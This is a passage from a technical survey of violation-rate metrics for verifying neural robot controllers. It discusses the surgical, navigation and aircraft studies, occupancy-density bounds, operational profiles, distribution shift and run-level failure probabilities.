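The same dangerous inputs now make up a smaller share. If the designer splits the wide region into two rules, one up to 0.07 m and one from 0.07 m to 0.5 m, the rates are 20% and 0%, and the plain mean is 10%. The same mistakes can therefore appear as 20%, 10% or 2.8%. In each case, they make up 1.4% of all laser readings up to 1 m, so a fixed reference domain removes this effect as well.

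Widening a region can also raise the rate. A robot with half a metre of space on its right can often turn right safely, and the wider rule would count those turns as violations.

### Six controllers for a surgical instrument

The surgical study by Pore and colleagues shows how much information an average can leave out. The researchers trained a controller to automate a step in partial nephrectomy, the removal of part of a kidney, in which an instrument holds fat aside while the surgeon works. On the da Vinci surgical robot, the surgeon can do this by switching to a third robotic arm, or an assistant can use another instrument. The researchers trained the controller in UnityFlexML, a simulator that models soft tissue and detects when an instrument touches an organ.

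A run has two phases. In the approach phase, the gripper is open and its tip moves from a random starting position to the fat near the tumour. In the retraction phase, the gripper holds the fat and lifts it to a target position. The reward increases as the tip gets closer to its current target, from −1 to −0.5 during the approach and from −0.5 to 0 during retraction. For safety training, the simulator also subtracts 1 when the tip leaves the safe workspace or the arm touches an organ. The researchers ignored contact with soft tissue near the tumour.

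Each phase could have six limits, a lower and an upper one along each of three axes. The researchers left out the upper y-limit for the approach because there is no obstacle in that direction, so eleven properties remain. They compared six controllers, all trained with PPO:

- Safe-PPO received the penalty for all eleven limits.
- Unsafe-PPO received no safety penalty.
- Primitive Safe-PPO is Safe-PPO after 400 rounds of training, about half of what it needed to learn the complete task.
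- Policies 4, 5 and 6 received penalties for three, three and five of the limits.

The table shows their violation rates in per cent. A dagger marks the limits used to train Policies 4, 5 and 6. The last four rows summarise the eleven rates.

| Limit | Safe-PPO | Unsafe-PPO | Primitive Safe-PPO | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Policy 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x | 24.4 | 91.4 | 32.0 | 0.0† | 14.0 | 86.7 |
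| Approach, upper x | 0.0 | 7.6 | 57.6 | 0.0† | 51.2 | 7.0 |
| Approach, lower y | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0† | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Approach, lower z | 9.4 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3† | 40.0 |
| Approach, upper z | 0.0 | 29.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0† | 32.3 |
| Retraction, lower x | 0.0 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 100.0 | 1.6† |
| Retraction, upper x | 0.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0† | 0.0 |
| Retraction, lower y | 0.0 | 75.0 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0† |
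| Retraction, upper y | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 0.0† |
| Retraction, lower z | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 0.0† |
| Retraction, upper z | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0† |
| Mean, approach | 6.76 | 38.06 | 37.92 | 20.00 | 15.90 | 33.20 |
| Mean, retraction | 0.00 | 17.83 | 40.45 | 9.95 | 22.78 | 0.27 |
| Mean, all eleven | 3.07 | 27.03 | 39.30 | 14.52 | 19.65 | 15.24 |
| Largest rate | 24.4 | 91.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.7 |

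The overall means agree with the paper's, apart from rounding. Two of the paper's three subtotals are mislabelled. The one labelled as covering both z-limits for the approach and both x-limits for retraction is the mean of the z-limits alone. The one labelled as covering the y- and z-limits for retraction is the mean of all six retraction limits.

At the lower x-limit, which is on the side of the spine, the Safe-PPO controller would move the wrong way on 24.4% of the inputs, but its average violation rate of 3.07% makes it look almost safe everywhere. Its mean is 6.76% for approach and zero for retraction. Pore and colleagues comment that the average doesn't show how violations are distributed and that breaking some properties would do more damage than breaking others. They also found that the controller rarely met violating inputs in simulation, so 24.4% is not the chance that it heads for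 the spine during an operation.

Safe-PPO is at least as good as Unsafe-PPO on all eleven limits, so the conclusion that the penalty made the controller safer doesn't depend on whether we use the mean rate or the largest. The penalty also lowered performance only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the tumour a camera could see, Safe-PPO averaged 0.41 and Unsafe-PPO 0.42. But the table doesn't show variation between training runs, so we can't tell how much the violation rates would change if the researchers trained the controllers again.

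Primitive Safe-PPO had a worse overall mean than the controller with no safety penalty, 39.30% against 27.03%. At about this stage of training, Safe-PPO's reward overtook Unsafe-PPO's because, according to the researchers, it had learned to approach the tumour while avoiding unsafe configurations. Its approach mean was still 37.92%, almost the same as Unsafe-PPO's. A controller can evidently learn a safe path and still respond badly to most inputs away from it.

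### Which of three controllers is safest

The ranking of Policies 4, 5 and 6 depends on the summary used. From best to worst, they rank 4, 6, 5 by the overall mean; 5, 4, 6 by the approach mean; and 6, 4, 5 by the retraction mean. By the largest rate, Policy 6 is best and the other two tie at 100%. Policy 4 has the lowest overall mean of the three, but it would move outwards on every input at the upper z-limit during the approach.

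The overall mean gives each rule the same weight, so a phase with more rules counts for more. Policy 4 scores better than Policy 6 as long as the approach phase carries more than about 42% of the total weight. It carries 45%, because it has five of the eleven rules. If the designers had combined a few approach limits into one rule, or written a few more rules for retraction, Policy 6 could have ranked above Policy 4 with both controllers unchanged.

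Including the two limits that all six controllers obey lowers every mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Without them, Safe-PPO's overall mean would be 3.76% instead of 3.07%, and Unsafe-PPO's would be 33.03% instead of 27.03%. Safe-PPO would therefore meet a requirement for a mean below 3.5% with these limits included, but not without them.

Pore and colleagues suggest weighting the properties by what surgeons know about the anatomy, but they don't propose any weights. Suppose the limit near the spine has a weight of 10 and every other limit a weight of 1. The weighted means are then 8.0% for Policy 4, 12.7% for Safe-PPO, 17.1% for Policy 5 and 47.4% for Policy 6. Policy 4 has a lower mean than Safe-PPO only when the spine weight exceeds about 6.2. Someone who chose the weights after seeing the results could therefore justify either controller, so surgeons should set them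 beforehand. In a weighted mean, many successes can also offset one serious violation. A limit that the instrument must never cross therefore needs its own requirement outside the average.

The union rate measures how often a decision breaks at least one of the rules. The table doesn't contain enough information to calculate it, and the paper gives neither the intervals nor the volumes of the regions. We can bound it if we assume that all eleven regions have the same volume and that opposite limits apply at opposite ends of the workspace. Safe-PPO's violations then fill between 0.244 and 0.338 times the volume of one region, depending on how much they overlap. The regions together cover between 4 and 11 times that volume, since an open gripper and a closed one never share an input. The union rate is therefore between about 2.2% and 8.5% of the covered inputs. If the regions differ in volume,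 it could lie outside that range.

### Training on the measured properties

The results for Policies 4, 5 and 6 also show how safety training on some limits affects behavior on the others. The next table gives each policy's mean rate on the limits it trained on and on those it didn't, with Unsafe-PPO's mean on the same limits in brackets.

| Controller | Limits used in training | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
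| Policy 4 | 0.0% (33.0%) | 20.0% (24.8%) |
| Policy 5 | 4.8% (37.3%) | 25.2% (23.2%) |
| Policy 6 | 0.3% (17.3%) | 27.7% (35.2%) |

Training almost eliminated violations of the limits it covered but made little difference to the rest. The paper's text reports zero violations of the properties used in training, but its table shows violation rates of 14.3% for Policy 5 at the lower z-limit of the approach and 1.6% for Policy 6 at the lower x-limit of retraction.

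Violations of some other limits became much more common. Policy 5 breaks the lower x-limit of retraction on 100% of inputs, compared with 11.3% for Unsafe-PPO, the controller with no safety training. Policy 4 breaks the upper y-limit of retraction on 49.2% of inputs, while Unsafe-PPO never does. Pore and colleagues suggest that a controller may compensate for avoiding one boundary by moving towards another, but say this needs further investigation. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain part of the increase, since each controller has only one set of rates.

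Policy 4 would have had a violation rate of 0% if measured only on the three limits used in its training, and 20.0% if measured only on the eight held back. A low rate on the rules used in training is therefore weak evidence about rules that nobody wrote down. Machine-learning researchers keep some data out of training for testing, and safety engineers could do the same with properties.

Marchesini and colleagues link training to measurement more directly by subtracting a sampled violation rate from the reward, as CROP does. At each step, the penalty covers only the properties whose regions contain the robot's current state, with the same number of samples from each. The penalty is therefore a plain mean that counts these properties equally, whatever the size of their regions, but an easily satisfied property that doesn't apply in the current state can't dilute it.

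Sampling makes this fast enough for training. On ten partly trained TurtleBot3 controllers, ProVe computed a mean rate of 76.53% over three rules in about two and a half minutes. An estimate from 100 samples gave 76.00% in about 0.05 seconds. After training, the researchers used an exact verifier to measure the controllers on the same three rules. The table shows the results for training among moving obstacles, with the paper's decimals converted to percentages.

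| Training method | Obstacle ahead | Obstacle on the left | Obstacle on the right | Mean | Largest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety penalty | 24% | 36% | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| Penalty for each collision | 32% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 32% |
| Penalty for the violation rate | 22% | 5% | 4% | 10% | 22% |
| Fixed limit on collisions | 8% | 11% | 18% | 12% | 18% |

Marchesini and colleagues call the controllers trained on the violation rate the safest overall because their three rates have the lowest sum. These controllers are best on only one of the three rules, and their highest rate is above the highest rate of the controllers with a fixed limit on collisions. The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs, which is 15 percentage points for the 22% in the table. However, the controllers with the collision limit didn't learn to navigate effectively among moving obstacles,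 so their low rates are of little use.

The sum is harder to interpret than a mean because it grows with the number of rules. With fixed obstacles, the sums in the same study range from 1.11 to 1.24, so they can't be proportions. The entries for the controllers with a collision limit add up to 1.17, but the paper prints 1.21. Marzari and colleagues report sums over five rules in the CROP study. To compare these with the sums of Marchesini and colleagues, we would have to divide the former by five and the latter by three, and the rules and sensors would still be different.

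Collisions in an environment the robots weren't trained in are a better test of training on the violation rate. Marchesini and colleagues used a new environment where robots could pass through obstacles, and counted each contact as a collision. Controllers trained on the violation rate had 2.3 collisions per target reached, compared with 4.0 for a collision penalty, 5.2 for no safety penalty and 7.3 for a fixed limit. Training on the violation rate made these robots safer, but they reached 7.7 targets on average, compared with 10.0 for robots trained with no safety penalty.

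In the CROP study, by contrast, controllers trained on hand-written rules had lower total violation rates on those rules than controllers trained with a collision penalty, with fixed obstacles (1.89 against 2.58) and with moving ones (1.83 against 2.17). But the same rule-trained controllers had the unexplained 84.9 collisions in the new environment, about 35 times as many as controllers trained with a collision penalty. Their violation rates on the training rules did not indicate this problem.

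The group later extended the method in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025), which gives the sampled penalty a probabilistic guarantee. They report fewer unsafe states and better performance than existing methods on standard benchmarks and robot navigation. Such a guarantee limits the error in the estimated violation rate, but not how often the trained robot will collide or how it will behave where no property applies.

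### Two broad aircraft rules and fifteen narrow ones

If violation rates for the written rules do little to predict violations of unwritten ones, a few rules that each cover many situations might be more useful than many narrow ones. The main evidence for this is the aircraft comparison by Corsi and colleagues, which estimates collisions from a dataset of dangerous encounters. The table shows the full results.

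| Controller | Violation rate on the two broad rules | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|---|
| acas_50 | About 50% | 14.21% |
| acas_40 | About 40% | 9.34% |
| acas_30 | About 30% | 8.22% |
| acas_20 | About 20% | 5.04% |
| acas_10 | About 10% | 3.71% |
| acas_05 | About 5% | 0.72% |
| acas_og, which meets all fifteen standard properties | Not given | 0.56% |

The paper gives a single rate for the two rules without explaining how it combines them. If the rate is a plain mean over two regions, a controller that always turned left near an intruder would break one rule every time and the other never, and would score 50%, the same as a controller that broke each rule half the time.

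The six controllers rank in the same order by violation rate and by collision rate. If the two rates were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 720, so the relationship is unlikely to be a coincidence. The correlation between them is 0.98, and a violation rate ten percentage points lower goes with a collision rate about 2.7 points lower.

However, Corsi and colleagues chose these six controllers for their evenly spread violation rates, and a wide spread makes a correlation look stronger than it would be among controllers with similar rates. The estimates also differ from a straight line by about one percentage point on average, while a two-point difference in violation rate corresponds to only about half a point in collisions. The comparison therefore supports choosing a controller with a 10% violation rate over one with 40%, but not one with 5% over one with 7%.

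Six controllers are also too few to show that two broad rules are as good as fifteen narrow ones. The best of them comes close to the controller that meets the standard properties, but there is only one controller of each kind. Corsi and colleagues don't report how the controller that meets all fifteen properties does on the broad rules, or how many of the fifteen the other six meet. We would need both results for many controllers to know whether those that do well on one set of properties also do well on the other.

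The 0.56% also shows a limit of any summary figure. This controller satisfies all fifteen standard properties, so its mean, largest rate, weighted mean and union rate on them are all zero, but it still chooses wrongly in some of the dangerous encounters. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the standard properties aren't informative enough to guarantee that aircraft avoid collisions.

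## Weighting the violating inputs by how often the robot meets them

A working robot meets some inputs far more often than others, so the violation rate is not a guaranteed upper bound on how often the robot breaks a safety property. Both of the 2021 papers that brought the rate to robotics say that it is an upper bound. Corsi and colleagues apply the bound to the actual probability of failure, and Pore and colleagues to the probability of violating the safety properties. If they were right, a rate of 3% would guarantee that at most 3% of the robot's decisions break the rule.

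### The evidence for the upper-bound claim

Corsi and colleagues support the claim with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. They plotted the inputs the controller met over 10,000 runs next to the inputs on which ProVe had found violations, and concluded that the controller rarely meets the violating inputs. Pore and colleagues made the same comparison over 1,000 runs of Safe-PPO, the surgical controller trained with a penalty for all eleven limits. Most of its violations occurred when the tip's y-coordinate was in the lowest fifth of its range and the target was fairly far away, and the instrument rarely met such inputs.

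Neither paper gives a count. If 10,000 independent runs had contained no violating input, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of runs contain one, or fewer than 0.3% if there had been 1,000 runs. But both papers describe such inputs as rare rather than absent, and the CartPole plot shows only the most frequent inputs, so it would omit violating inputs that the robot meets only occasionally. The surgical plots show two of the controller's eight input variables. The researchers fixed the others at sampled values, so the plots could miss violations that occur at different values.

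Corsi and colleagues also use the CartPole plots to argue that ordinary testing would miss these violations, which might then appear in deployment. This warning matters most if the deployed robot may meet violating inputs more often than the test runs did, but in that case the plots don't support the upper-bound claim.

The aircraft comparison is consistent with the claim, since the six controllers' estimated collision rates were 14% to 37% of their violation rates. However, the dataset behind those estimates doesn't show how often aircraft get into each situation. The controller that met all fifteen standard properties still had some estimated collisions, so a violation rate can't be an upper bound on accidents in general. It could at most be an upper bound on how often the controller breaks the written rule.

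### When the rate is an upper bound

To test that narrower claim, we need the occupancy density $d(x)$, which measures how often the running controller meets inputs near $x$, relative to uniform sampling of the property region. A density of 3 means three times as often. If we scale the region's volume to 1 and write $V$ for the set of violating inputs, the violation probability for decisions inside the region is

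$$p=\int_V d(x)\,dx.$$

This equals the violation rate $r$ multiplied by the average density over $V$. So $r$ is an upper bound on $p$ exactly when the robot meets violating inputs no more often, on average, than uniform sampling would. With uniform inputs, the density is 1 everywhere, so $p=r$.

Suppose violating inputs fill 1% of the region, but the robot meets them in 5% of its decisions there. The average density over $V$ is then 5, and the true probability is five times the supposed upper bound. This could easily happen to a robot that has learned short paths close to obstacles, if its mistakes are close to obstacles too. It could also happen to the robot in Marzari's thesis that alternated endlessly between the same moves. If one of the two or three inputs in such a loop were violating, a tiny volume would account for half or a third of the robot's decisions.

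The 5% is a share of the decisions the robot makes inside the property region. If it makes only a tenth of its decisions there, violations make up 0.5% of all decisions, which is below the 1% rate. A robot can't break a rule more often than the rule applies, so if it enters the region rarely enough, the upper-bound claim is true for the share of all decisions even if the controller makes the wrong choice every time the rule applies.

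The claim can fail for a whole property set even when inputs are uniform. Safe-PPO's rate of 3.07% is a mean over eleven limits, but under the previous section's assumptions the controller could break at least one limit on as many as 8.5% of the covered inputs. The rate can also be too low if the program leaves undecided cells out of the violating total.

The average density can also differ widely between controllers, so ranking them by volume may not give the same order as ranking them by behaviour. In simulations by Corsi, Kim and Fox, one indoor controller had 21.1% of its input volume uncertified, and the shield replaced 0.12% of its actions. Another had 8.8% uncertified, and the shield replaced 1.13% of its actions.

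### The density bound

If we know the maximum density $d_{\max}$, we can replace the 2021 claim with a correct one:

$$p\le d_{\max}\cdot r$$

The density averages 1 over the whole region, so its maximum is at least 1, and this bound is never lower than the violation rate. Taking the maximum over only the violating inputs could give a lower bound, but we would then need to know how often the robot visits those inputs.

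Corsi, Kim and Fox prove a bound of this kind for a robot with a shield. Their verifier certifies part of the input space as safe, and the shield checks actions chosen outside that part, so violations can remain only on inputs that the verifier certified by mistake. Let $\mu$ be the certified share of the volume, $\rho$ the largest fraction of it that may be wrong, and $\bar d$ the maximum occupancy density of the shielded robot, averaged over the steps of a run. Proposition 1 in their paper states that, with the verifier's chosen confidence, the share of decisions that violate a property is at most

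$$\rho\,\bar d\,\mu.$$

The bound holds because the wrongly certified inputs fill at most $\rho\mu$ of the volume, and the robot meets no input more than $\bar d$ times as often as uniform sampling would.

In one of the paper's indoor tasks, $\rho$ was 0.5% and $\mu$ was 78.9%, so the bound is 0.39% times $\bar d$. The paper gives no value for $\bar d$. If it is above about 253, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless, and a robot with many sensors can reach such a density in ordinary operation. If this robot, which has eleven laser readings, always kept to open space, where every reading is in the upper half of its range, all its decisions would fall in $1/2^{11}$ of the volume, and the density there would average 2,048.

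The maximum is also hard to measure. Counting visits to each cell gives the average density there, but the density may peak much higher somewhere inside the cell. Smaller cells would show the peak better, but each would contain fewer observations. The safety module in the indoor task has 23 inputs, so even splitting each input's range in two makes 8.4 million cells.

The density sometimes has no finite maximum. Twelve of those 23 inputs come from the large model, and three of those twelve are a one-hot code for the target, in which one number is 1 and the other two are 0. If the code is exact, it takes only three values, so all the robot's decisions fall in a part of the input box that has no volume. The density is then infinite, and Proposition 1, though still correct, gives no limit. The density is also infinite if every run starts from exactly the same configuration, because in runs of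 500 decisions, one decision in 500 would then fall on a single point.

### Inputs that cannot occur

The surgical controller of Pore and colleagues has this problem because of how they chose its inputs. Apart from the gripper's state, it receives three coordinates for the tip, three for the current target, and the distance between the two. These seven numbers form a seven-dimensional box, but the first six determine the last:

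$$q=\sqrt{(x-x')^2+(y-y')^2+(z-z')^2}$$

The physically consistent inputs therefore form a six-dimensional surface inside the box, like a line inside a square. This surface has no volume, so almost every input counted in a violation rate over the box is physically impossible. For one patient, the target is fixed in each phase, so only the tip's three coordinates vary freely.

A simplified instrument that moves along a line shows how much the violation rate can differ from how often the controller errs in use. The instrument's position $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and its target is at 1, so the distance input $q$ should always equal $1-p_t$. If the controller moves the wrong way whenever $q$ is within 0.01 of the correct distance and behaves correctly otherwise, the violating inputs form a narrow band that fills 2% of the square of possible inputs, but the real instrument would move the wrong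 way at every step. A controller that behaved correctly only inside the band would have a violation rate of 98% but never make a mistake in use.

Impossible inputs also weaken the visit comparison in the surgical study. In 1,000 runs, Pore and colleagues found a linear relationship between the tip's y-coordinate and its distance from the target, which is plausible for an instrument following similar paths to a fixed point. But in their plot of violations, they varied those two inputs over their full ranges. Many combinations in that plot could not occur with the other coordinates at their fixed values, so the instrument would not have reached them whether or not it had learned to be safe.

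Impossible inputs can make a controller look more dangerous or safer than it is. This happened in the earlier navigation task with memory, where most of the sampled memory states could never arise.

One reply is that a robot with a broken sensor may receive combinations of inputs that geometry rules out, and it still has to act on them. Pore and colleagues similarly argue that perturbed inputs may be rare on a real robot but can have fatal consequences. This is a good reason to test some inconsistent inputs, especially when they come from separate sensors. It is less convincing for the surgical distance if the software calculates it from the same two positions that it passes to the network, because a wrong position would then produce a matching wrong distance.

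Faults aren't uniformly distributed either. A dead laser beam might always read zero, and ordinary noise leaves a reading close to its true value. Noisy readings therefore lie in a thin layer around the consistent surface, and an engineer could measure violations in that layer. The share of violations in the whole box would still be a poor estimate of the violation rate when a sensor fails.

### Restricting the region and replaying logs

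The simplest way to remove impossible inputs is to sample only the numbers that can vary independently and calculate the rest from them. For the surgical controller, we would draw the two positions, calculate the distance between them, and run the network on all seven numbers. A verifier can do the same if we put a layer that calculates the distance in front of the network. Boetius and colleagues put a linear layer there to handle normally distributed inputs that depend on one another.

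They also describe how to restrict a box with linear inequalities. Their program computes the probability that an input is both violating and inside the restricted region, then divides it by the probability that an input is inside the region. This works for a slanted workspace boundary but not for the surgical distance, because the consistent inputs have probability zero in the original box and the program would have to divide by zero.

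Other restrictions are harder to write down. No simple formula describes which combinations of eleven laser readings a building can produce, so we would need a floor plan or a simulator. Even a region with only consistent inputs gives equal weight to readings from a corridor the robot uses all day and readings from a corner it never enters.

We can estimate the missing frequencies from logs of real or simulated runs. We take the logged inputs the property applies to, check the controller's choice on each, and count the violations. Successive inputs are nearly identical, so the confidence interval should treat whole runs as the independent observations. If the robot has a shield, the log must include the action the controller proposed, because the shield will already have corrected the action the robot carried out.

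Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, set out what such a log should record. Their example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which allows or blocks a planned manoeuvre. Each entry contains the monitor's input and decision, the software version and the driving conditions. The assessor selects one "slice" of the log, such as dry daytime city driving at signalled intersections, at 10 to 15 m/s, with software version 5.2. In their invented log, the car's speed changes from 14.9 to 15.1 m/s and back between successive decisions, so one drive can contribute to several slices.

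In their example, someone must also judge whether each decision was correct, which is difficult after an intervention. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary. A written safety property avoids this difficulty because its formula can be checked on every input and output. But the check covers only the rule, and the log still has to record which rule the controller broke. Salako and Muhammad found that data without details of the type of failure can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the data conservatively.

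Engineers must also keep stress tests out of this calculation, because they would give rare conditions too much weight. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which concerns learned controllers for continuous industrial processes, describes a search that concentrates on the border between success and failure. A separate "deployment contract" specifies the distribution of conditions that the controller must handle, and only inputs drawn from that distribution count towards its estimated failure probability.

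### Weighting cells by visit frequency

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a system meets in use its operational profile. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided a classifier's input space into small cells, estimated how reliable the network was in each one, and combined the estimates according to the operational profile. This gave a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level.

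We can weight each cell from ProVe or a similar program by the share of the robot's decisions that fall in it, instead of by its volume. In the earlier example with two inputs, dividing the box into four cells gave one safe cell and three undecided ones, so the violation rate was between 0 and 75%. If the robot makes 70% of its decisions in the safe cell, the violation probability is between 0 and 30%, but if it makes only 10% of them there, the upper limit rises to 90%. These limits don't depend on where in a cell the inputs fall, because a "safe" label covers the whole cell.

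The weights also change which cells are worth dividing, so Boetius and colleagues divide the undecided cells with the highest probability rather than those with the greatest volume. Their method works with any distribution that has a formula for the probability of a box. This includes mixtures of simple distributions and Bayesian networks, which describe how inputs depend on one another.

Li and colleagues did the calculation for normally distributed inputs, which they use to model noise. For nine ACAS Xu networks, their bounds on the probability of a safe output were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart within six and a half minutes, while a basic branch-and-bound program timed out after two hours on all nine. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the bounds were 8 to 65 points apart, so the widest barely constrain the probability. *BaB-prob* reports better results than earlier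 methods on problems with a medium or large number of inputs.

These bounds are proven only for the distribution the engineer enters. A normal distribution around one point may describe sensor noise well, but it is unlikely to describe everywhere a robot goes. Estimating a detailed distribution from logs is also difficult, because twelve inputs with ten intervals each give a trillion cells, almost all of which would be empty.

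Engineers therefore have to simplify, and the simplification can understate how often dangerous cases occur. Suppose two neighbouring laser readings are each very short in 2% of decisions, and always together, because the same wall causes both. A model that treats the readings as independent predicts that both are very short in only 0.04% of decisions. If the controller fails exactly when both are very short, the model underestimates the failure rate by a factor of fifty.

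If logs are available for the same controller, replaying them is simpler than weighting cells and doesn't require a model of the distribution. Weighted cells are more useful for predicting what would happen under a different profile, such as that of a building where the robot hasn't yet worked, because the engineer can keep the verified labels and change only the weights.

### Bounding a family of distributions

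We can look for a bound that covers every plausible distribution instead of choosing one. The density bound does this for all distributions whose density never exceeds a cap $c$. The violation probability is then at most $c\cdot r$. If $c\cdot r$ is at most 1, no smaller bound holds for all these distributions, because a robot could meet every violating input with density exactly $c$. The earlier case with a rate of 1% and a probability of 5% is the worst case for a cap of 5.

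Mixing a list of operational profiles in different proportions gives another family of input distributions. Suppose a controller has violation probabilities of 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.2% in three buildings. The overall probability is a weighted average of the three, so it can't exceed 1.2% however the owner divides the robot's decisions among the buildings.

We could also allow for a limited departure from one profile. If at most 2% of decisions move to inputs outside that profile, and we know nothing about those inputs, a violation probability of 0.1% could rise to 2.1%. Almost all of this bound comes from the 2% allowance, so measuring the original 0.1% more precisely would hardly improve it.

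If a proof shows that the controller never breaks the rule in the region, the violation probability is zero for every distribution over the region, including those concentrated on a surface or a single point. A very low violation rate is a weaker guarantee in practice, because a robot might spend much of its time in the small part of the region that violates the property.

### When the controller, site or users change

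All these methods depend on information that can become outdated:

| Method | After retraining | At a new site | With new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting the region | The old violating share no longer applies | Limits based on the old layout may exclude inputs that now occur | The share still ignores which inputs have become common |
| Replaying logs | The logs show where the old controller went | The logs lack the new layout | The logs contain the old users' goals and starting positions |
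| Weighting cells | Both labels and weights may be wrong | Labels still hold, but weights may be wrong | Labels still hold, but weights may be wrong |
| Bounding a family | Both the rate and the density cap may be wrong | The new profile may be outside the family | The new profile may be outside the family |

Retraining changes a controller's inputs as well as its decisions, because the robot's actions determine what its sensors receive next. The invented TurtleBot3 controller had a violation probability of 0.1%, and something was close on the robot's right in 2% of its decisions. Suppose retraining teaches the robot shorter paths that raise this share to 10%. If the robot still turns the wrong way in the same fraction of those decisions, the violation probability rises to 0.5%. An engineer who replayed the old logs through the new controller would still get 0.1%, because the share in those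 logs is still 2%.

Reweighting the old logs could correct this if we knew how much more often each input occurs under the new controller. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes the same difficulty in electricity grids, where the controller influences the operating conditions. The operator doesn't know the ratio needed for reweighting, so the method checks a fresh sample from current operation instead.

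Moving the same controller to another site can have a larger effect. If the TurtleBot3 moves to a building where the target lies in the rightmost quarter of directions in 60% of close passes, its violation probability becomes 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%. That is twelve times the figure for the first building, although the violation rate is still 25%. Users can also change the violation probability through the goals and starting positions they choose. A surgeon who usually brings the instrument in from the side of the spine would start more runs near the limit where Safe-PPO has its highest violation rate.

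*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) measures how a guarantee breaks down. The method lets a large robot model decline to act, and aims to keep violations at or below 5% of executed actions. The median violation rate was 2.7% under the original conditions and stayed below 5% in three tests with changed conditions, including a switch to a different group of tasks. When noise exceeded the range used for calibration, the median rose above the limit, to 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. Calibrating on a slightly wider range than expected gives some protection, but a new underlying model requires a new calibration.

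The most direct remedy is to collect new data. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes a system that switches between controllers to avoid unsafe states, which changes the states it meets. The method therefore tests the finished system on new runs, with starting states drawn from the deployment distribution. An engineer who follows this approach has to run the new controller, either in a simulator that may differ from the site or at the site under supervision, before knowing how often it breaks its rules.

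## From single decisions to whole runs

The previous section dealt with probabilities per decision. To predict how many runs contain a violation, we also need to know how many decisions a run contains and how strongly violations cluster in the same runs.

Take a controller with a violation probability of 0.0001, or 0.01%, per decision. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 1,000 decisions in under two minutes, so a run of that length contains 0.1 violations on average. The share of runs with at least one violation is

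$$\Pr(\text{violation in a run})=\frac{np}{m},$$

where $n$ is the number of decisions, $p$ is the violation probability per decision, and $m$ is the average number of violations in the runs that contain any.

Since $m$ is at least 1, at most 10% of runs contain a violation. This is the union bound, and it holds however the decisions depend on one another. If the decisions are independent, the share of runs with a violation is $1-0.9999^{1000}$, or 9.5%. If violations always come in clusters of fifty, with at most one cluster per run, the share is 0.2%. In the extreme case where a run breaks the rule either at every decision or not at all, it is 0.01%.

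The union bound holds however violations are clustered, but it is useful only when the probability per decision is very low. To guarantee that at most 1% of these runs contain a violation, $p$ would have to be 0.001% or less. For one indoor robot, Corsi, Kim and Fox's bound is 0.39% per decision multiplied by the maximum occupancy density, which is at least 1. Over 500 decisions, the union bound is then at least 195%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. A proof that the controller never breaks the rule avoids this problem, because the bound is then zero for a run of any length.

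### Recovery, and accidents without a violation

A robot can often recover from a violation. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seven large robot models on 50 simulated kitchen tasks and 40 tabletop tasks. It used rules about sequences of events, such as keeping a stable grip on an object until releasing it, and turned each rule into a small program that monitors a run step by step. A standard monitor keeps reporting a violation after the first one occurs. *SafeManip* added a recovery condition that resets the monitor, which made it possible to count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasted.

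They divided the number of violations by the number of times a situation covered by the rule arose, such as a new grasp. In the kitchen simulator, this figure rose from about 0.03 on the shortest tasks to about 0.075 on the longest. Multiplying the figure from the shortest tasks by the number of such situations in one of the longest would therefore underestimate the violations by a factor of about 2.5. The figure can also exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. For the rule about contamination from raw food, it was between 1.15 and 1.96 because one contaminated object can cause several violations.

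Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per situation as successful ones, but successful runs were not always safe. In tasks that involved plating or serving food, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per situation, compared with 0.06 for all runs.

To get from violations to accidents, we need two more quantities:

$$\Pr(\text{accident})=\Pr(\text{violation})\cdot\Pr(\text{accident}\mid\text{violation})+\Pr(\text{accident without a violation})$$

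Suppose 0.2% of runs contain a violation and the robot recovers in nine out of ten of those runs. Violations then lead to accidents in 0.02% of runs. If another 0.1% of runs end in an accident that no written rule covers, the total accident rate is 0.12%, and eliminating every violation would prevent only a sixth of the accidents.

It can therefore be better to define failure for the whole run, for instance as a collision or a dropped object, and estimate its probability directly. We can do this with a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, or by running the controller many times.

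### Bounding failure with a model

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced MOSAIC, a program that computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Its inputs are the trained network, equations for how each action changes the robot's state, and the probabilities of any faults. In the paper's experiments, the fault was a "sticky" action, which the robot has a 20% chance of carrying out twice.

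For a single starting state, the calculation is simple. With two possible outcomes per step, a run of seven steps can follow at most 128 paths, and we can add up the probabilities of those that fail. But there are infinitely many starting states, so MOSAIC groups them into boxes:

1. Split each box until the controller takes the same action everywhere in each piece. As in ProVe, the program bounds the network's outputs and cuts undecided boxes in half.
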